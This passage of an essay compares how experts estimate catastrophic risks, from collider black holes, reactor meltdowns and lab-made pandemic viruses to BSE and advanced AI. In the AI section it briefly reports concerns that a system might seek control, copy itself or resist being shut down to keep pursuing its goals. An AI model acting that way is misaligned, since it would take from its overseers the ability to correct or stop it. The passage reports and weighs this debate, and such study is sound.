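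Ord and colleagues praised the LHC's black hole analysis for using several layers of argument. A mistake about quantum theory could still defeat two of them together, the arguments from decay and from electric charge. The evidence from old stars is more independent, but *The Black Hole Case* notes that it relied on eight white dwarfs and that the data for five of them came from a single paper. The astronomers who measured those stars probably did not expect anyone to use their results in a safety case.

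### Pencils and dragons

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove with complete certainty that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause such a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two remote possibilities cancel out. The possibilities do not cancel out for a collider, because physicists had described ways in which running the machine might be dangerous but no comparable way in which leaving it off might be.

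Several physicists made a similar objection about the LHC. Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes Nima Arkani-Hamed's joke that the collider had a minuscule probability of making "dragons that might eat us up". Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, said that quantum mechanics gives a pen a tiny chance of falling through a table, yet this never happens. Johnson calls this a straw man, since the critics feared something much more specific than strange quantum events in general. He is right, but the physicists also had reason to worry that a member of the public who hears "very small" may think scientists expect the event to happen occasionally.

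CERN therefore avoided giving probabilities. Engelen said its officials were told to call the probability zero, and the theorist John Ellis agreed with a colleague who thought it wise never to use the word "probability". Saying "zero" prevents one misunderstanding but creates another, because a listener cannot tell whether it means the disaster is impossible or the physicists trust their argument completely.

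Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black hole analysis, said in a talk at Oxford that if the laws of physics allowed dangerous black holes at the LHC, the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived was below 10^-40. That figure assumes that the star is as old as astronomers think and that the model correctly describes how black holes form and grow inside it. The chance that one of these assumptions is wrong is far greater than 10^-40.

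Another objection is that the formula depends on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to calculate. To show how low it would have to be, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that assuming so low a figure without a substantial argument would be overly bold.

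Even if the formal argument against a strangelet disaster is flawed, a physicist could plausibly give another reason to think the disaster unlikely. It would require several unlikely things to be true, and a mistake in an argument about lunar soil would not make any of them more likely. Lisa Randall, a particle physicist at Harvard, wrote that the exact probability was unnecessary because it was clearly negligible, but in the same book she warned that a low estimate is meaningless if its assumptions are much more uncertain than the result. The disagreement is therefore about how likely a disaster would be if the formal argument failed. If one reader says one in a thousand and another says one in a million, their estimates of the total risk will differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither can prove the other wrong.

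Finally, Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might contain an error. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it does, in which case readers should use the reported probability of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that it doesn't, in which case they should use the corrected probability of one in a million. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about one in 10 million. Even a reader who strongly doubts the method should therefore raise the reported estimate about a hundredfold.

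### Estimates that accidents have tested

Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk assessment against smaller, more common accidents where possible. Nuclear reactors and spacecraft allow this check because they sometimes fail without ending the world.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated that an American reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its analysts traced how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine, and multiplied the probabilities of those failures. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low.

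Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted the following year. By 2011 American power reactors had run for roughly 3,500 years in total without another such accident. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 16%, so the American record does not refute the estimate. The worldwide record looks worse. In about 14,500 reactor-years, five cores melted in three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, not counting some smaller partial melts. That is one accident per 4,800 reactor-years or so, about four times the estimated rate. The comparison is not quite fair, because WASH-1400 examined two American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. Fukushima is more relevant to Ord and colleagues' argument about layers. One tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors, and anyone who had treated their safety systems as independent would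 have badly underestimated the danger.

The Space Shuttle gives a clearer result. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the official report on the accident. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was.

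These cases show that an official figure can be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand even when the people doing the work have a much better estimate. The reactor study was off by a modest factor, if at all, and the engineers at NASA were close, so the cases do not show that every low estimate is wrong.

### Two estimates for the same virus

In 2014 and 2015, experts used much the same accident data to assess research on modified influenza viruses and reached very different results. Some laboratories had altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported almost all research on dangerous organisms but objected to work intended to create viruses that could cause a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had done such experiments, defended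 their safety.

*Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell's summary of two estimates. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory per year, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work at a single laboratory. They thought such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability, that gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier estimated one pandemic in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

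Both began with American records of accidents involving dangerous organisms. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, laboratories sent in 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infected worker, and none of these workers died or infected anyone else. Fouchier accepted the reports as a starting point because they were recent and probably reflected current safety standards.

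The largest difference came from Fouchier's (2015) argument, in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, that his own laboratory was much safer than average. Experienced staff handled animals in pairs, all experiments took place inside closed cabinets, and workers wore masks and had been vaccinated against the same type of virus. Each precaution is sensible and should reduce the risk, but the reductions have to multiply to get from once in a few thousand years to once in 33 billion. Seven independent precautions that each stopped nine accidents in ten would cut the risk by a factor of 10 million. They would do much less if a single problem could defeat several of them, such as a tired team, a badly fitted seal that nobody reported, or a vaccine that did not match the altered virus.

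The two sides also disagreed about what to infer when no infections are reported. One side argued that the eleven infections must have had other causes, because American laboratories had reported no accidental viral infections in those years. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, answered that a record of zero infections only sets an upper limit on the risk, here 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. They added that workers had caught infections in high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom, and that laboratories generally underreport such cases.

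The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of country and laboratory. Fouchier was estimating the risk from one careful group, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby were closer to estimating the risk from the whole field, including laboratories that might copy his experiments with less care. A government deciding whether to allow this kind of research needs the estimate for the whole field. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals by 2017. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher rate applied to all of them, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years would be about 13%. Their lower rate gives about 1.4%, and Fouchier's gives about 4 in a billion.

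*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarizes a later, detailed estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in such research at 0.002 to 0.1% for the whole United States. This is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would imply for a country with several such laboratories, but much closer to their figure than to Fouchier's.

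To apply the formula for argument failure, suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's precautions do not work together as he assumed, and that the risk in that case is the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates. This possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million per laboratory-year, about 33,000 times his estimate. To accept his figure of once in 33 billion years, a reader would have to be almost perfectly certain about how people and equipment behave in a laboratory. Nobody has evidence that strong, so his figure is not credible as an overall risk, even if his laboratory was exceptionally safe.

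### How a court could test a safety claim

A judge is in a worse position than a scientific reader. *The Black Hole Case* describes how lawsuits against the LHC failed on questions of jurisdiction before any court had considered the danger. Had one gone further, the judge would have faced physics that only a small community of specialists could follow, most of whom hoped the machine would run. Johnson proposed that courts leave the physics alone and examine how likely the assessment is to be wrong. He suggested four tests:

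| Possible weakness | What a court would examine | Johnson's evidence on the LHC |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is wrong | How new it is, and whether specialists still dispute it | New theoretical work had undermined two earlier safety arguments since 1999 |
| The work contains mistakes | The length of the argument, its assumptions and its data | A complex paper with many untested assumptions |
| Honest people have misled themselves | Pressure to agree, tight schedules and the treatment of dissenters | A close-knit field in which the LHC dominated CERN's work |
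| The assessors have something to gain | Their employers, funding and career plans | All the main authors on black holes had ties to CERN |

Courts are better equipped to answer these questions than questions about quantum gravity. They can order an organization to hand over internal documents, and they can question witnesses under oath about who raised doubts and what happened to them. This kind of inquiry has worked after accidents. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle.

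In his later chapter, Johnson added that a court could compare what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. Randall, for example, thought it reasonable to rely on physicists about the LHC, but when writing about the financial crisis she stressed that experts have conflicts of interest and overlook unlikely events. Johnson asks why physicists should be exempt. Randall admitted that she did not quite know how to deal with the problem. Such comparisons can help expose a double standard, but greater confidence in physicists may be justified here because they have tested their theories far more precisely than economists have.

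Similarly, the four tests can show that an assessment is unreliable, which raises P(not A), but they are almost no help in estimating P(X|not A). Johnson himself suggested using general error rates in science, of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, as a ceiling on the risk from the LHC. That ceiling is valid only because it assumes the worst case, in which every error leads to disaster, and it is far too high to guide a decision. Nearly every large experiment would also fail his test for conflicts of interest, since the people who understand an experiment best usually work on it. A judge who stopped every project that failed the test would stop a lot of harmless research.

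It would make more sense to treat a poor result as a reason to order a better assessment. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, develops Johnson's tests in this direction. His proposed review would judge only whether the existing assessment is as reliable as it should be, without ruling on the physics or putting a number on the risk. A finding against the assessment would not automatically ban the project, and an international agency, rather than a court, could carry out the review. The physicist Francesco Calogero had already suggested improving assessments by having one team try to evaluate the danger objectively while a second tried as hard as it could to show that the experiment was unsafe. This would work best if the second team's members had no stake in the project and began well before the machine was ready to start.

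## Whether experts who reassured have been right

Few people can check a safety calculation, but anyone can ask how often experts who gave similar reassurances were right. Both sides in arguments about dangerous technology appeal to this record, citing either the officials who insisted that British beef was safe or the scares that came to nothing.

### How to keep score

A public claim about a danger can turn out in four ways:

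| | Harm followed | Little or no harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reassured | Failed reassurance: British beef, 1990s | Sound reassurance: the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine |
| Experts warned | Sound warning: damage to the ozone layer | False alarm: swine flu in the United States, 1976 |

False alarms and false reassurances can have very different costs. If a precaution costs $1 million and the harm it prevents would cost $1 billion, the precaution pays for itself as long as more than one alarm in a thousand is real. So people may have been right to take precautions even if many of the alarms were false.

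Real cases are often hard to place in the table. The National Academies note that dividing errors into false positives and false negatives helps in comparing their consequences, but that actual problems are seldom so clear-cut. A correct warning can also prevent the harm it predicted. Governments phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, so most of the feared skin cancers never occurred. Someone who looked only at the number of cancers might mistake the warning for a false alarm.

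Nobody can judge reassurances about existential risk by how often they have been right, because a failure would leave no one to record it (an observer selection effect). Smaller cases have to serve as evidence instead. They can show how experts and officials behave when they reassure people, but not whether a particular feared event is physically possible.

The choice of cases also biases the result. Suppose experts give 1,000 reassurances and ten of them fail. Historians write about all ten failures but only ten of the 990 successes, because dangers that never appeared are less interesting. Half the reassurances they describe failed, although the true rate was 1%. A collection of groundless scares has the opposite bias and makes reassurances look more reliable than they are. Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of past reassurances, so the true failure rate is unknown.

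### Reassurances that failed

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists at the time fired protons at nuclei, and so few hit that the experiments used far more energy than they released. But Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of using neutrons in a chain reaction. The first reactor ran in December 1942. Rutherford had been right about the methods he knew, but he was mistaken to rule out methods that nobody had yet discovered.

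Rutherford's remark is an awkward example of reassurance because he was dismissing a benefit rather than a danger, though it still implied that nobody needed to worry about an atomic bomb. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was less sure in private than in public, and had advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

Admiral Leahy's assurance to Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off shows a different weakness, which is how easily a listener can mistake expertise in a neighboring subject for expertise in the right one. Leahy added, as Nielsen quotes him, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". He was one, but his experience was with chemical explosives, and many of the physicists building the bomb expected it to work. The case is therefore weak evidence of how reliable experts are in their own field.

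British beef is a much better test, because officials made specific safety claims over several years and a public inquiry later examined them. In 1986 British veterinary scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease that spread through feed containing the remains of infected cattle. A working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded in 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. The working party based this partly on evidence from scrapie, a similar disease that had been common in sheep for over two centuries with no apparent harm to people who ate them.

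This was a natural-trial argument, like the physicists' argument from cosmic rays, and it failed because BSE did not behave like scrapie. Southwood's group had no measurements showing that the two diseases posed the same risk to people. The group warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong, but the warning received much less attention than the reassurance. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras.

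In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a new fatal brain disease, variant CJD, probably because of exposure to BSE. The disease has since killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, the BSE Inquiry found in October 2000 that the government had followed a policy of "sedation" to prevent panic and protect beef exports, but had not deliberately lied. The Inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. Driver (2000), in *BSE*, reported that it also criticized Colin Maclean, a former head of the Meat and Livestock Commission, which promoted British meat. The Inquiry found that a 1995 advertising campaign contained hyperbole, and that the Commission's statements in 1990 had exaggerated the safety of beef and suggested that existing precautions were unnecessary.

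That last suggestion was particularly harmful. Beef was safer by 1990 because a 1989 ban kept cattle brains and spinal cords out of human food, but the ban worked only if slaughterhouses removed them carefully. The Inquiry found that officials had not properly explained the possible danger to the people who enforced such rules. The claim that the danger was remote weakened the measures controlling it.

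The most alarming figures about BSE were also far from the outcome. In 2000 epidemiologists calculated that variant CJD might eventually kill as many as 136,000 people in Britain, more than 700 times the number who have died so far. This was an upper limit, and anyone who took it for a forecast would have been badly misled.

### Alarms that were false

Critics of regulation argue that such stories leave out many needless scares. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case histories (2001) covered only ignored warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that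 somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few works, including several by critics of regulation.

They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. They defined high confidence as 67 to 95%. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews, and then at individual studies. If expert panels disagreed without a good explanation, they usually declined to call the case a false alarm. Their verdicts were:

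| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three genuine false alarms were a 1977 American decision to put cancer warnings on saccharin, long delays in approving irradiated food, and the planting of extra corn in 1971 to guard against a blight that did little damage that year. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but apparently through a process that does not occur in people. Hansen and Tickner thought regulators could not have known this when they acted.

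In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with swine flu and one died. The virus resembled the one that had caused the 1918 pandemic, and every earlier new strain of influenza on record had caused a major epidemic. A panel of experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than among others.

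Experts made both kinds of error in this case. They warned of an epidemic that did not happen, and many of them assured the president that the vaccine was safe and that there was little to lose. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until an epidemic looked more likely. That would have kept most of the protection at much less risk, but officials feared they could not distribute the vaccine in time.

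Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases, less than 5%, and concluded that fear of false alarms should not discourage justified precautions. Their figure depends heavily on which cases are counted. If we count only real risks and genuine false alarms, the share rises to 4 out of 32, or one in eight. They also counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it, which is reasonable in a study of overregulation but not in a study of whether warnings were correct. Doctors who defended the MMR vaccine were right whether or not any government had restricted it. Adding all eleven unregulated alarms gives 15 out of 43, or about a third, but that is too high because some of them were real dangers, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

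The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, made a similar complaint about the definition in an opinion piece published by Cambridge Network. Cox (2007) made a more technical criticism in *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as "real". For example, he objected that the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations with disease as proof of a cause.

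Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They list the evidence on BSE as still unsettled, although the agency's first volume had used BSE as an example of a warning ignored. Still, critics of regulation had chosen many of these cases as their best examples, so the small number of clear false alarms is some evidence that they are less common than the critics claim.

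The two collections show that respected experts have made both kinds of mistake, often enough that an expert's word alone cannot justify a claim that a risk is one in a million. Their word would be enough only if experts were right far more consistently than anyone has shown them to be. Neither collection gives a usable failure rate for experts.

### What AI researchers disagree about

Nobody can check the claims about superintelligence yet, because it hasn't been built. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. LeCun thinks fears of extinction are badly mistaken, while Hinton and Bengio share them.

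LeCun argues that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, lack a working understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well. In September 2026 Alliancy reported that he still considered them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He expects a different design to succeed gradually, with time to correct mistakes. Engineers would give such a system objectives and build in limits on its behavior, then improve those limits over many years, as they improved jet engines.

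He also denies that intelligence brings a desire for power. People compete for dominance because they evolved as social animals, whereas orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating one another. A machine would want power only if somebody designed it to. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that a system could be more intelligent than people in general and still pursue a goal without understanding what its makers meant by it.

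Hinton replies to the argument about dominance that an AI system could seek control without an evolved drive to do so. More control will usually help it achieve whatever goal people give it, and an intelligent system may work this out. He also thinks digital minds have an advantage over biological ones. Thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and combine them by exchanging the numbers that store what they know, while people have to explain things slowly in words. He once thought machines would take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, but he changed his mind and left Google in 2023 to speak freely. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20%.

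Bengio is most worried about systems that pursue goals of their own. Such a system might resist being shut down, because it could not achieve its goals afterward, and competition pushes companies to build it anyway. He has proposed developing AI that explains and predicts but does not act. His worry about systems with their own goals partly answers Mitchell, because a system may understand what people want without having any reason to do it.

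LeCun and Hinton disagree partly about timing, but mainly about whether dangerous goals would arise without anyone intending them. LeCun's record on timing is mixed. In 2022 he said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and later language models answered such questions easily. He was wrong about what text can teach, but that doesn't show he is wrong about whether a capable machine would seek power.

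Companies that build AI also warn about it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 a staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for restraint. That September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment.

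### What surveys of researchers found

Prominent people may not represent their field. The individual estimates AI Impacts collected in 2023 ranged from about 1%, for a catastrophic AI takeover, to near certainty that a powerful AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Since 2016 the group has also surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. About 15% of those invited answered the 2023 survey, or 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents still thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

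AI Impacts asked one group of respondents how likely advances in AI were to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and the median answer was 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median answer of 10%. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered each question, but a difference this large suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate in mind.

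Their predictions about progress were just as sensitive to wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for full automation of every occupation until 2116. The two milestones are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Although the surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, they don't reliably measure the size of the risk. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, so the 2023 answers should not be taken as current opinion.

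### What happened when forecasters debated

Someone who knows a lot about AI may not be good at estimating probabilities, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for several months in 2022, and the results appeared in 2023. The 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters, made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. The organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

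The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups' estimates. Some of the specialists had entered the field because they worried about these risks, so they were not a random sample.

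In 2024 the institute published a smaller study of why people failed to agree. The institute recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and asked them to read and argue together for eight weeks. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant 25%. At the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

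Participants could generally explain the other side's view, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds. The most useful was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. However, the median sceptic put the chance of some extremely bad outcome involving AI over the next thousand years at about 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly a disaster could happen and whether people would have time to respond.

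### Who underestimated AI progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since been settled. In 2025 the institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the specialists had given an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%.

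The institute has since started a larger panel, and in 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported that its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, so at least on this question, superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do.

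These results make it harder to dismiss the people who warn on the ground that they exaggerate what AI can do. They test forecasts of catastrophe only indirectly, because such a forecast combines two judgments:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI arrives)

A sceptic who gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and catastrophe a 0.2% chance if it does, puts the total risk at 0.1%. Learning that powerful AI is certain to arrive would raise that total only to 0.2%. In the 2024 study, both groups already thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. Dividing their final forecasts by that figure gives a chance of catastrophe, if it arrives, of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 22% for the concerned. Nearly all of their disagreement was about how likely catastrophe is if powerful AI arrives, which no benchmark measures.

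Fast progress can also affect the second factor, because it leaves less time to develop safeguards. Sceptics who relied on slow progress to give institutions time should therefore become more worried, while those who believe that machines will not seek power have less reason to change their minds. The institute also found no clear relationship in the tournament between people's accuracy on settled short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk, so we can't use that accuracy to judge whose long-term estimate to trust.

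### Why the experts disagree

The simplest explanation is self-interest. It clearly mattered with beef, where officials wanted to protect exports and the Meat and Livestock Commission existed to promote meat. Hansen and Tickner also cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited respected scientists to deny possible hazards. AI companies have far more money at stake, and people who warn about AI can also gain attention and funding.

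Nielsen finds this explanation too glib, because many people who worry about AI have given up fortunes they could have made by building it, and because sceptics have a stronger interest in staying alive than in getting rich. The second point is less convincing than the first. An executive who stops work loses a great deal of money but is hardly any safer if rivals continue. Self-interest can therefore give even someone who thinks the danger is real a reason to carry on, and it can make reassuring arguments seem better than they are.

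Self-interest does not easily explain why the builders themselves issue warnings. Cynics suggest that the warnings advertise how powerful the products are, or invite rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, made a more specific complaint to Reed (2026) in June, before Amodei's essay. He thinks fewer than ten people, including company heads and political leaders, could slow AI development if they agreed to, but that the company heads want only measures that bind everyone. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators goes a little further, though evaluators alone do not slow development.

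Selection probably explains part of the split. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to study its dangers, so safety specialists will report more concern in surveys than engineers will. Selection also operates inside companies. Irving describes a possible "evaporative cooling effect" on people's trust that a model's good behavior will carry over to new situations. If researchers who doubt this tend to leave, the remaining staff will be more confident on average, even without new evidence. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the company's methods are safe.

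The best-supported explanation is that the two sides start from different assumptions. Participants in the 2024 study had little to gain from either answer and spent weeks considering each other's arguments, yet they hardly changed their views. Irving's disagreement with Amodei also began before most of the money was at stake. In about 2018, when both worked at OpenAI, Amodei argued that a model trained on good behavior would continue to behave well as it became more capable. Irving expected a sudden change once models surpassed their human supervisors, and he still does.

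Irving gives an example from DeepMind's Sparrow project, in which researchers trained a model to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they later taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems. This is evidence that good behavior does not always carry over to a new task, though it doesn't show what would happen with a superintelligence, and Irving accepts that more capable models generalize better. He thinks the companies' methods might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will, because all the evidence comes from models still below human level in important respects.

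## How much risk the benefits can justify

Even if experts agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, somebody would still have to decide whether the benefits were worth the risk. Few people have named a limit on acceptable risk, and their limits differ by a factor of more than a billion billion.

### Compton's three in a million

The earliest known limit on acceptable risk comes from Arthur Compton, in a conversation about the atomic bomb that the novelist Pearl Buck described in 1959. In her account, as AI Impacts quotes it, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Calculations put the chance slightly lower, so the work continued.

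The Los Alamos report gave no such probability, and Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up. It is also suspicious that the calculated risk was only just below the limit. But Compton lived for three more years without correcting Buck's account, and Kent infers that he probably did say it. The number is some evidence of the risk Compton would have accepted, but not of the actual risk from the bomb.

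About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of extinction comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton weighed the risk against the danger that Germany would win the war, though he told Buck it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If the bomb lowered the chance of a German victory by one percentage point, someone who would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk for that benefit must think extinction about 3,300 times as bad as a German victory. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, so a limit based on that threat should have been lower by then.

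### 120 expected deaths

Physicists who defended the RHIC collider called its risk acceptable without first saying how much risk would be acceptable. Dar and colleagues derived a bound of 2 × 10^-8 from the rate of supernovae and called it "safe and stringent". The first version of the Brookhaven review even called a bound of 1 in 5,000 "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent multiplied these probabilities by the 6 billion people then alive. The bound of 2 × 10^-8 allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest bound he considered from the revised review, 10^-5, allows up to 60,000. He thought the government clearly would not have let RHIC run if a radiation hazard were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, and he guessed that most people would put the acceptable number below about ten. He argued that, since people are usually averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone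 is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number.

Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, called this multiplication "absurd". His reaction is understandable, because for one person a risk of 2 × 10^-8 is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But RHIC would have imposed that risk on 6 billion people at once, and a regulator has to consider all of them.

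A better reply is that a bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Kent agreed that the true risk could be exactly zero, but argued that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance by itself should be willing to proceed even if the risk were that high. The collider physicists also had theoretical arguments. If a reader gives those arguments a 99.9% chance of being right and applies the bound only to the remaining 0.1%, the 120 expected deaths fall to 0.12. Kent warned that the two kinds of argument are not fully independent, because the bounds also rely on some theory. His criticism therefore refutes the claim that the bounds alone were enough, but it does not show that running RHIC was wrong.

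### From radioactive waste to the whole world

Kent derived a stricter limit from British policy on radioactive waste. Regulators wanted the yearly risk of serious harm to the people living nearest a disposal site to be below one in a million. An accident at such a site might kill about five people, so the policy tolerates about 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year. Extinction would kill 6 billion people, so the same limit on expected deaths allows a yearly extinction risk of roughly 10^-15.

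Under the same policy, people living in the future deserve as much protection as people alive now. Kent supposed that a population of 10 billion, each living 100 years, could occupy the Earth for another billion years. That makes 10^17 future lives, about 10 million times as many as he had counted before, and lowers the acceptable risk to 10^-22 a year. He admitted that the step was controversial, because it is unclear who suffers the loss when people are never born. He suggested asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Anyone who thinks it would not be has little reason to accept the stricter limit.

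| Limit | Acceptable extinction risk | Expected deaths with 8 billion people alive |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, for AI that answers humanity's greatest questions | "might be as high as" 2% | 160 million |
| Compton, for the atomic bomb | 3 × 10^-6 | 24,000 |
| The "asteroid test" | 10^-9 a year | 8 a year |
| Kent, from radiation policy | 10^-15 a year | 1 in 125,000 years |
| Kent, counting future people | 10^-22 a year | 1 in about 1.25 trillion years |

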